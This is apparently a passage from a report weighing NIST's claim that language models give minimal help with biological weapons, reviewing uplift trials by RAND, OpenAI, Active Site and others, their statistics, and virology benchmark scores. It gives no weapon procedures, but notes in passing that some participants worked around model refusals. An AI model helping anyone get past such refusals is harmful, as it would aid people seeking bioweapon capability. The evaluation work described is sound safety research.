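Demonstrations without a comparison group still make news. *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Dance's article for *The New York Times*, describes chats in which Esvelt got dangerous material from several companies' chatbots. Esvelt considered some of it too dangerous to share. The chats are useful to the companies, which can't fix a weakness they don't know about, and Esvelt has consulted for two of them. But he is a genetic engineer who knows which questions to ask and can tell when an answer is right, so his chats are weak evidence of what a novice would gain.

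NIST's reference list includes the MIT paper and the system card but not the paper by Gopal and colleagues. In section 2.1, NIST appears to cite the MIT paper only to support a cautious statement about what "could" happen, and in the next sentence it sides with the controlled studies. Readers who follow the link to the MIT paper will find a prediction that language models will make pandemic agents widely accessible, but the Profile does not mention this disagreement.

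NIST was right to trust the controlled studies more, because they at least measured what models add beyond search engines, and it should have given that reason. It should also have mentioned that the system card reported several hours saved over using search engines. That report is weak evidence, but it appears to contradict the claim that models offered little beyond "traditional search engine queries".

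## Controlled studies of attack planning

NIST's phrase "minimal assistance" rests on the RAND and OpenAI studies, which did have an internet-only group. In both, the differences between people with and without a language model were too small to be statistically significant, but this does not show that the models made no difference.

### RAND's red teams

Mouton and colleagues recruited 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a firm with biosecurity specialists, and divided them into 15 cells of three. The main experiment used twelve "red" cells. RAND wanted each to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with language models. The cells played one of four attackers: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region, or a private military company. For each attacker, one cell had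 only the internet, one also had a language model that RAND calls LLM A, and one also had LLM B. RAND assigned the cells at random. It did not name the models because it did not want single examples to shape a product's reputation.

Each cell had seven weeks to write an operational plan, with a limit of 80 hours per member. Cells could not use the dark web, printed material or non-English sources.

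Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored each plan alone, met for two days to hear the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores, and scored it again. The biologists judged whether the biology would work and the security experts judged the rest of the operation. RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean:

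viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This penalizes lopsided plans, which makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of only 2.2, although its ordinary average is also 3.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
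| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Mean | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight red cells with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points lower than the four internet-only cells (p = 0.64). The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the models made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Cells with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only cells (p = 0.87), and cells with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). No plan came close to 7, the lowest score that RAND counted as satisfactory.

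Cells with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher on operations than the internet-only cells (p = 0.14), which was the closest thing to a benefit. They scored 0.50 points lower on biology (p = 0.68). One LLM A cell had picked a plan that avoided the harder biology, which left it more time for the operation, so its high operational score may be due more to that choice than to the model.

Chat logs and interviews help explain why the models added so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. LLM B was more willing to answer but slow, and its users had to check its answers. In one scenario, the cell with LLM B was pleased with the model and said it had got the information it needed, but then received the lowest score of the twelve. This is a good reason to distrust studies that rely on users' or experts' impressions of how helpful a model is.

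Mouton and colleagues also searched the logs for troubling answers and found some, but judged that these generally mirrored what was already on the internet.

### Who was in the cell

The other three cells worked on scenario 3. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. One scored 2.12 with LLM A and the other scored 1.25 with LLM B. A "black" cell, very experienced with language models but with no background in biology or operations, scored 5.24 with LLM B, the highest of all 15 cells. Three cells using LLM B on scenario 3 scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. That four-point range is about eighteen times the average difference between cells with and without a model.

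The black cell's success is weak evidence that the model helped. Judging by the logs, its members scored well on biology mainly because they read the academic literature diligently, and their skill at getting past refusals did not affect the result. The cell's score may also be too high. The cell started late, only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. If its score were half a point lower, the black cell would come second.

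RAND concluded that the makeup of a team mattered more than access to a model, and Matthew Walsh (2024) drew the same lesson in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The finding is mildly reassuring about the models of 2023, which did not make up for weak teams. But it also makes the experiment less informative, because large differences between teams can hide a moderate effect of the model.

A single unusual team could also change the result. The internet-only cell in scenario 4 was the only one to spend the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise, and RAND suspected that it had underperformed. Without scenario 4, the cells with a model would trail the internet-only cells by 0.57 points instead of 0.22.

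No crimson cell worked with only the internet, so RAND can't say whether a model helped these less knowledgeable teams. They might have done even worse without one.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI tested more people on smaller tasks. Fifty participants had a doctorate in biology and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use only the internet and the other 25 to use both the internet and GPT-4. Each participant worked alone under supervision for up to five hours on five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat.

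Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks, each on a different agent and process so that no participant would learn how to make any particular weapon from start to finish. The graders, who did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4, scored accuracy (whether the answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation from 1 to 10. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

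Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and their completeness by 0.82. The students gained 0.25 and 0.41. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 were about as accurate as experts without it. Innovation scores were low in every group. OpenAI warned that the gains in completeness might partly reflect differences in how much was written down, since language models produce long answers and people who search the internet do not record everything they find.

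GPT-4 helped experts more than students, but the experts used the unrestricted research version. The students used the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals. The study can't separate the effect of expertise, such as knowing what to ask, from the effect of the unrestricted model. Students with the unrestricted version might have gained more than 0.25 points.

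OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, its threshold for increased concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not statistically significant. Hardly anyone scored 9 or 10 except on the first stage, coming up with an idea, which appeared to be the easiest.

Some people in the GPT-4 arms never used the model, which would make its effect look smaller. OpenAI kept them in the analysis because a real attacker might also ignore a useful tool.

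### The correction for multiple comparisons

OpenAI used a t-test to compare the average scores. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only improvement. OpenAI ran it for every combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, making 50 comparisons.

Running many tests creates a problem. If GPT-4 had no effect at all and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be

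1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For fifty tests, a p-value would have to be below 0.05 / 50 = 0.001 to count as significant. OpenAI does not state the number it divided by. None of its differences were significant after the correction, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

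Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, focused on the footnote in an essay published four days after the study. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for cases in which researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one looks interesting. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to the model makes people more accurate, and needed only one test to check it. He thought the company had inadvertently underreported the risk.

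The objection is largely right about accuracy, which most people would have picked as the main outcome before seeing any data. But OpenAI also measured innovation, time and difficulty and found no benefit on them, so singling out accuracy afterwards is itself a mild form of cherry-picking. The objection is also weaker because the test was one-sided, and so needed less evidence to reach significance than the more common two-sided test.

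Marcus also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the five results are not independent, because the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to score higher on all of them.

His most striking figure comes from a task on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with 1 of 25 without it. The difference is fourfold but involves only five people. If those five would have scored that high with or without GPT-4, random assignment would have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time.

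OpenAI had already conceded much of this. It wrote that standard statistical methods guard against false alarms, but that in testing for dangerous capabilities, missing a real danger may be far worse. Marcus also considered the matter unsettled, and called for a larger group of experts and a single test chosen beforehand.

### What the studies could have missed

A study's statistical power depends on the number of participants and how much their scores vary. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is roughly

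(1.96 + 0.84) × SD × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of people per arm and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points. With 25 people per arm, the result is

2.8 × 3 × √(2/25) ≈ 2.4 points

On a ten-point scale, that is a very large effect. If the true effect of GPT-4 were a 0.88-point increase in scores, such a study would fail to detect it about four times in five. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 180 people per arm, and more with a Bonferroni correction.

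The 3 points are only an illustration, and a person's average over five tasks should vary less than their score on one task. If OpenAI's footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88, the standard deviation of their averages must have been below about 1.9. The smallest reliably detectable difference would then be about 1.5 points, still well above the gain OpenAI observed.

A 95% confidence interval calculated from the RAND scores in the table runs from −1.25 to +0.80. This is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, so the models may have made plans considerably worse or somewhat better. For LLM A alone, the interval runs from about −1.8 to +2.0. The wider range matters because an attacker can choose the more helpful model.

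Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. This is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant, so the study would have missed a true effect of that size about half the time. They also estimated that a sample ten times as large could detect a difference of 0.22. That figure seems too low, because precision grows with the square root of the sample size. By that rule, detecting a difference of 0.22 would take about sixteen times as many cells, or nearly 600 people.

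"No significant difference" therefore means that the data are compatible with no difference, though they may also be compatible with a worrying one. To support a claim of safety, researchers can run an equivalence test, in which they decide beforehand how large an increase they would tolerate and check whether the data rule out anything larger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for studies of uplift. RAND's combined result would pass if the limit were one point but fail if it were half a point. Nobody had set a limit, and OpenAI said it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous.

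Vaccaro and colleagues also express uplift as the ratio of the score with a model to the score without one. RAND's ratio is 0.94 and OpenAI's is 1.15. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect that studies should be able to detect. That example does not suit scores with a maximum, because five times RAND's internet-only average would be 17.6 on a scale that ends at 9.

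Developers still mistake weak evidence of an effect for evidence of no effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial with a significant outlier and concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The small sample and the outlier justify only a weaker conclusion.

### Scores and what they leave out

Walsh thought both organizations might have overstated their results, since RAND had tested only planning and OpenAI only access to information. He also wanted RAND to name its models so that others could check whether different models give different answers.

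He also criticizes OpenAI's scoring, which gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later steps in that part of the task, even correct ones. OpenAI's reason was that an attacker who fails at a basic step can't go on to the next. That is realistic, but the scores may not reflect help with the later steps. The rule probably also makes scores more erratic, which reduces statistical power.

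Walsh suggested examining why plans failed as well as how badly. Mouton and colleagues similarly proposed dividing the scores into finer categories, because two plans can both score 4 for quite different reasons. They also wanted more teams with better-matched skills, and a shared starting point for the plans.

Walsh was less accurate in saying that OpenAI had used only one threat scenario, because its five tasks concerned different agents. But he identified a real dilemma over who should run these studies. A company that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, while an outside institute may not have access to unreleased or unrestricted versions. OpenAI could give its experts a version of GPT-4 that answered everything, whereas RAND's teams had to work with models that refused.

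### Does the evidence support NIST's sentence?

"Minimal assistance" fits RAND's average result well. It also fits the results for OpenAI's students, but slightly understates those for the experts, who did better with GPT-4 on every task. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NIST about the experts' gains in its June 2024 letter, which cited both Marcus and Walsh. NIST published the final Profile seven weeks later without mentioning the gains or the small samples.

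The two studies are also not fully independent, because Gryphon Scientific worked on both. The firm supplied 18 of the 45 participants and two of the eight judges for RAND's exercise, and helped design it. It also wrote and graded the tasks in OpenAI's study. Anything the firm overlooked about what an attacker needs could have affected both results.

NIST could have cited a third trial, which Meta described the same month in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two had six hours to plan a biological or chemical attack, with or without Meta's model, and experts found no significant uplift. Meta said it had calculated the sample size it needed, but Vaccaro and colleagues list that size as not provided.

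NIST also inferred that the models did not substantially increase the likelihood of an attack. This inference is weaker because both studies scored only written work. RAND expected that carrying out a plan would be harder than writing one. Larger studies have the same limitation. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 participants in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, but they acknowledge that their experts' estimates of success are projections, because nobody carried out the plans.

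Neither study properly tested the people NIST was most concerned about, those without scientific training. OpenAI's students had all studied some biology and were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected. RAND's crimson cells were closer to the people NIST had in mind, but had no comparison group.

Both studies contain a better argument for NIST's conclusion, which the Profile leaves out. RAND cites a terrorism database that records only 36 attacks with biological weapons in fifty years, out of 209,706 attacks in total. OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. If the information is already available and biological attacks are still this rare, access to it is probably not the main barrier, and a model that provides only information would add little to the risk.

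Both studies also tested models that are now old. RAND's were from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI's was a June 2023 version of GPT-4. RAND stressed that it had not measured how far those models were from being useful to an attacker, so even a modest improvement might have been enough. RAND later published a paper that took the opposite view of newer models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their evidence includes a historical case study but no new version of RAND's experiment.

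## Trials of novices with and without a language model

Measuring how well tacit knowledge protects against misuse requires laboratory trials that test whether untrained people get further with a language model. Several groups have now run such trials, and others have given novices longer and harder tasks at a computer. The two most informative trials, both released in February 2026, compared novices using models from mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. In one, the models made novices several times more accurate on computer tasks, but in the other they made no clear difference to how many novices finished a series of laboratory tasks.

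### Biology questions at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, worked through about two hundred written questions over two months. They alternated between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each to one condition, usually for a single long task. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most written questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

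People in the model condition could compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. People in the other condition searched the web with AI summaries turned off.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval shows that this figure is an odds ratio:

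odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is accuracy with models and p₀ is accuracy without them. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, so the ratio p₁/p₀ is closer to 3.4. That is still a large effect, and the interval is far from 1, the value for no effect. But novices with models got more than four out of five answers wrong on this measure. The scoring was strict, as many questions counted as correct only if the person picked every true statement and no false ones.

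| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | not tested |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | not tested |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that experts had also taken. The comparison favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30. Extra time can't fully explain the result, though, because novices without models had the same time limit and did far worse.

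Long-Form Virology was the only set on which models did not help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, models helped on the other tasks partly by making it easier to find the right material. The evidence for this is thin, since few people did the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

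The models usually scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2 percent, while novices using them scored 25.3 percent. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. One possible reason is that a novice may not be able to tell which of two answers about virology is wrong.

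Safeguards rarely hindered the participants who had language models. Zhang and colleagues used language models to classify participants' notes, and found no sign of difficulty with safeguards for 89.6 percent of this group. The classification seems unreliable, since it also recorded model refusals for 22 percent of the people working without a model. Still, accuracy could not have risen so much if the models had refused most questions.

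The results for the written questions come from only ten people, most of them on-site staff and some with experience testing language models. Alternating the conditions largely canceled out differences in ability among the ten, but they were still not typical users.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of this kind. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, provided part of the funding. The 153 participants were novices at laboratory work, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half came from biology-related fields. Most were undergraduates.

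Active Site randomly assigned 77 of the novices to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Each had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no procedures, so they had to work out a method and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could not ask another person for help, in the laboratory or online. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests, so refusals were less of an obstacle than in RAND's exercise.

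The five tasks used harmless materials and together represented the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as the main outcome. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

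Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent).

| Outcome | Difference with models | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | +13.6 points | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 points | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | +6.3 points | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
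| Pipetting | +4.2 points | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 points | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences were statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 53 people succeeded with models and 42 without. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner, with an interval from one to eleven days. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success was statistically significant (79.7 percent against 62.5 percent, p = 0.025). But that analysis excludes people who dropped out, and the p-value was not corrected for testing several tasks. A Bonferroni correction for four tasks would have required a p-value below 0.0125.

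After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines weak starting assumptions with the data to estimate how probable each size of effect is. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that language models multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 85%. This analysis probably gives the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers had not planned it in advance.

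They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of these, the completion rate was higher among people with models than among those without. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because the steps largely count the same people again. Someone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also completed the first three. A separate analysis that allows for this overlap put the probability of a benefit between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. Models therefore probably helped people get further, even though they did not clearly help more people finish.

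### Smaller laboratory trials and developers' planning trials

Before Active Site's trial, laboratory studies had been very small. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Their three-day task was to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three people with the model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one without it. If the model made no difference, a split at least this favorable to it would occur by chance about 26 percent of the time.

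The researchers' observations are more useful than the score. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that trials like theirs should concentrate on describing how people use a model, because such trials will rarely have enough participants for a statistical test. They are clearly right about a trial of ten people. But a description can't show how much more likely a novice is to succeed with a model, and NIST's conclusion about likelihood depends on that difference.

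They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish, since a model can't add much if everyone succeeds without it. Active Site's core tasks met that condition, but its trial shows the drawback that there is little to compare if people with models hardly ever finish either.

According to Hong and colleagues, the earlier studies that were small, short or both include laboratory work by Anthropic and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

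Developers' trials have mostly tested planning. Anthropic ran trials with novices before releasing Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, both found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. Results from trials this small can justify precautions, but they aren't enough to establish that a model is safe.

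Amazon's trial was much larger and the only one of these to cover all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Gupta and colleagues compared plans written with a model Amazon had not yet released to plans written with an ordinary search engine. One group had the model from the start, another never had it, and a third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. For three of the four kinds of weapon, participants needed at least one relevant college course, so they were not complete beginners. The experts who scored the plans did not know who had used the model.

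Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the model raised a score by at least 10 percent of the scale and the increase was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Both conditions had to hold for people writing a new plan and for people revising an old one. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then added training and filters to address this, and says the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

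This rule is demanding. The 0.88-point gain that OpenAI's experts got from GPT-4, on a scale from 1 to 10, would have fallen just short of the 10 percent mark, even if that had been the only condition. A model that greatly helped people write a first draft but did not help them improve one would not have met the rule either, although a real attacker might need help only with the first draft. Amazon's result for biology therefore does not rule out a smaller benefit. This may partly explain why Amazon and Anthropic reached different conclusions about biological planning, though they also tested different models on different tasks.

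Experts rated the Amazon model's instruction expert-level in 69 percent of the chemical cases, but people with the model did not write materially better chemical plans than people with a search engine.

### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes the figure of 4.16 as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Better models can't explain the difference, because Active Site used largely the same ones as Zhang and colleagues.

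Part of the gap comes from how researchers express the results. In tests at a computer, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, from 5 to 17 percent. In the laboratory, success at growing cells rose by 13.6 points, from 55 to 69 percent. The gains are similar in points, but accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4 and success at growing cells by a factor of 1.25, because a percentage can rise by a large factor only if it starts low. Some of the gap remains however the results are expressed, because models did not raise completion of the core tasks.

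A more important difference is what people do with a model's output. In a written test, someone can copy a correct answer and get full marks without understanding it, and four out of five participants with models asked for direct answers to key questions. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the model's instructions, even if they are perfect. Laboratory steps also have to succeed in order. Active Site's participants could not begin producing a virus until they had grown cells successfully, whereas a wrong answer to one written question does not stop anyone from trying the next.

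Tacit knowledge probably matters too. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This makes sense if people learn physical technique more easily by watching than by reading.

Models seemed to help most with growing cells, even though that task depends on tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy. Experts had expected novices to find it hard, but more than half of the people without a model managed it. Assembling DNA depended much more on information, because participants had to analyze sequences and choose the right pieces. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for this task. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but did not get them right any sooner.

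So some of the laboratory failures happened because novices lacked correct information. This gives some support to Brent and McKelvey's view that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. It also gives reason to expect more help from later models, since they are more likely to correct a wrong sequence than poor manual technique. Hong and colleagues note that specialized biology systems released since their trial make fewer such errors.

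Novices may also have got less out of the models than they could have. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, but 40 percent of those with models never uploaded an image, an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Those who used the models more were not noticeably better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in tasks done on a computer, where novices often did worse than the models they were using. People who are good at asking models questions might gain more in both settings.

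Finally, the laboratory trial had a floor effect: so few people succeeded in either group that even a real difference would have been hard to see. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. The observed rate was 6.6 percent, and the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from that rate. More time might have helped, since people with models were further along when the trial ended, but they might also have got stuck at the same later steps as everyone else.

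### From uplift to the likelihood of an attack

NIST inferred from small uplift that the effect on the likelihood of an attack was also small, without an estimate of how the two are related. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked for estimates of this relationship in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after the Active Site results were known.

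Most forecasters had expected models to help much more. The median forecast for completing the core tasks was 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were closest, with 8 and 16 percent. People who can do the work may underestimate how hard it is for novices.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If a future trial found that 25 percent of people with models finished the laboratory work, compared with 5 percent without, their median estimate was 0.7 percent, more than double the initial figure.

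These numbers are opinions, and the same people had just been wrong about the trial. But the pattern is plausible. Novices are only one possible source of an outbreak, and better laboratory skills do not give anyone a motive or materials. Even so, an increase from 0.3 to 0.7 percent in the chance of 100,000 deaths adds 400 expected deaths for that year, before counting larger outbreaks.

### What is left of NIST's conclusion

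NIST wrote that the effect of AI depends on which barriers stop attackers, and these trials tested different barriers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices can find and apply information. Amazon tested whether they can turn it into a plan, including a plan for obtaining materials. Active Site tested information and laboratory work together, because participants had to find their own procedures before following them. Active Site supplied the materials and the laboratory, so its trial did not test whether a model helps people obtain them.

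In the earlier formula P = a × b × c, Active Site in effect set c, the chance of obtaining materials, to 1 and measured a × b. If information had been the main barrier, and the gain at a computer had carried over in full, success should have more than tripled. The trial makes so large a gain unlikely, because the 95% interval for the core tasks ends at a 2.62-fold increase. On these tasks, either something other than access to information held most of the novices back, or the models gave them information that was not good enough.

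NIST's phrase "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" no longer describes what language models do for novices in biology. By mid-2025, people with models were far more accurate than people with a search engine. But NIST was writing about planning attacks and creating biological threats, and the evidence on those is mixed. Anthropic found notable uplift, while Amazon found no uplift in biology that met its standard.

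The other half of the conclusion, that models do not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack, still holds for novices with mid-2025 models. It has better support than in 2024 because a trial has since tested laboratory work, but the support is still limited because the interval includes a more than doubled success rate with models.

NIST's prediction that making a weapon will continue to require expertise also holds up fairly well. Of 153 people given free use of a fully stocked laboratory, 144 failed to complete three simplified tasks in eight weeks. Real weapons work would be harder, because an attacker would have to set up a laboratory and combine the steps. But the barrier is not absolute, since five people completed the core tasks with no help beyond the internet, and an attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

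All of this evidence goes out of date quickly. METR (2026), a research group whose staff include a co-author of the Active Site trial, reports that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, which METR considers affordable because one leading biology benchmark cost more. It proposes running such trials about twice a year. The models of December 2026 are well over a year newer than those Active Site used, and the forecasters' median prediction for a repeat in 2026, a 7 percent success rate with models, may prove too low.

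METR also stresses that the trial directly tested only one danger, that a novice could use AI to do laboratory work otherwise beyond their ability. It did not test whether models help teams of experts design something new. A trial with experts would be much harder to run, because they are harder to recruit than students and there is no established procedure to judge their success against.

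## Tests of models alone, and what developers and governments concluded

A laboratory trial takes months, and new models come out faster than that, so developers base most of their decisions on tests that are quicker to run. They question the model without human participants and compare its score with experts' scores. On one such test, in virology, the first model to beat the typical expert came out in February 2024, five months before NIST published the Profile. The test did not exist until 2025, so nobody knew this at the time.

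### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organization, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which Zhang and colleagues later gave to novices. Each of its 322 questions describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how SecureBio developed them. Sixty-eight virologists, averaging nearly six years of research experience, contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

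For the human baseline, virologists answered only questions in areas they had named as their own strengths. They averaged 22.1 percent.

That sounds very low for experts on home ground, but it reflects the strict scoring, under which one misjudged statement usually spoils the whole answer. Suppose a question has five statements and someone judges each correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of getting the question right is then

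accuracy = q⁵

Someone who guesses (q = 0.5) gets about 3 percent of questions right. A score of 22 percent corresponds to judging about 74 percent of the statements correctly, and a score of 52 percent corresponds to judging about 88 percent correctly. The format therefore makes moderate differences in knowledge look large. OpenAI has used a different set of 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, on which the average human score is 40 percent.

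| Who or what took the test | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 (before release, April 2026) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | Anthropic |

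At launch, o3 outscored 94 percent of the virologists when SecureBio compared it with each of them on the same questions. A year later, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the first model to do so.

The last three scores in the table come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026. Small gaps between them mean little. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the test, and under the old version Opus 5 scored 59 percent and Mythos 5 scored 56, which reverses their order. Scores from different companies are even harder to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, places Beam among the highest-scoring models, but Beam was tested on only the 107 questions without images from a 279-question version of the test.

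### What a score can show

A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test is good evidence that a model can give the kind of advice that a junior researcher would otherwise get from an experienced colleague. Earlier evidence didn't show this. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* cites an older test of hazardous knowledge on which o1 scored around 87 percent and experts 60. That test concentrated on theory, so there was reason to doubt that it measured much laboratory skill. The Virology Capabilities Test partly resolves that doubt because its questions focus on practical failures and exclude anything a web search could solve. High scores on it also weaken the claim that language models can't acquire tacit knowledge, at least the weak kind, which scientists could write down but usually don't.

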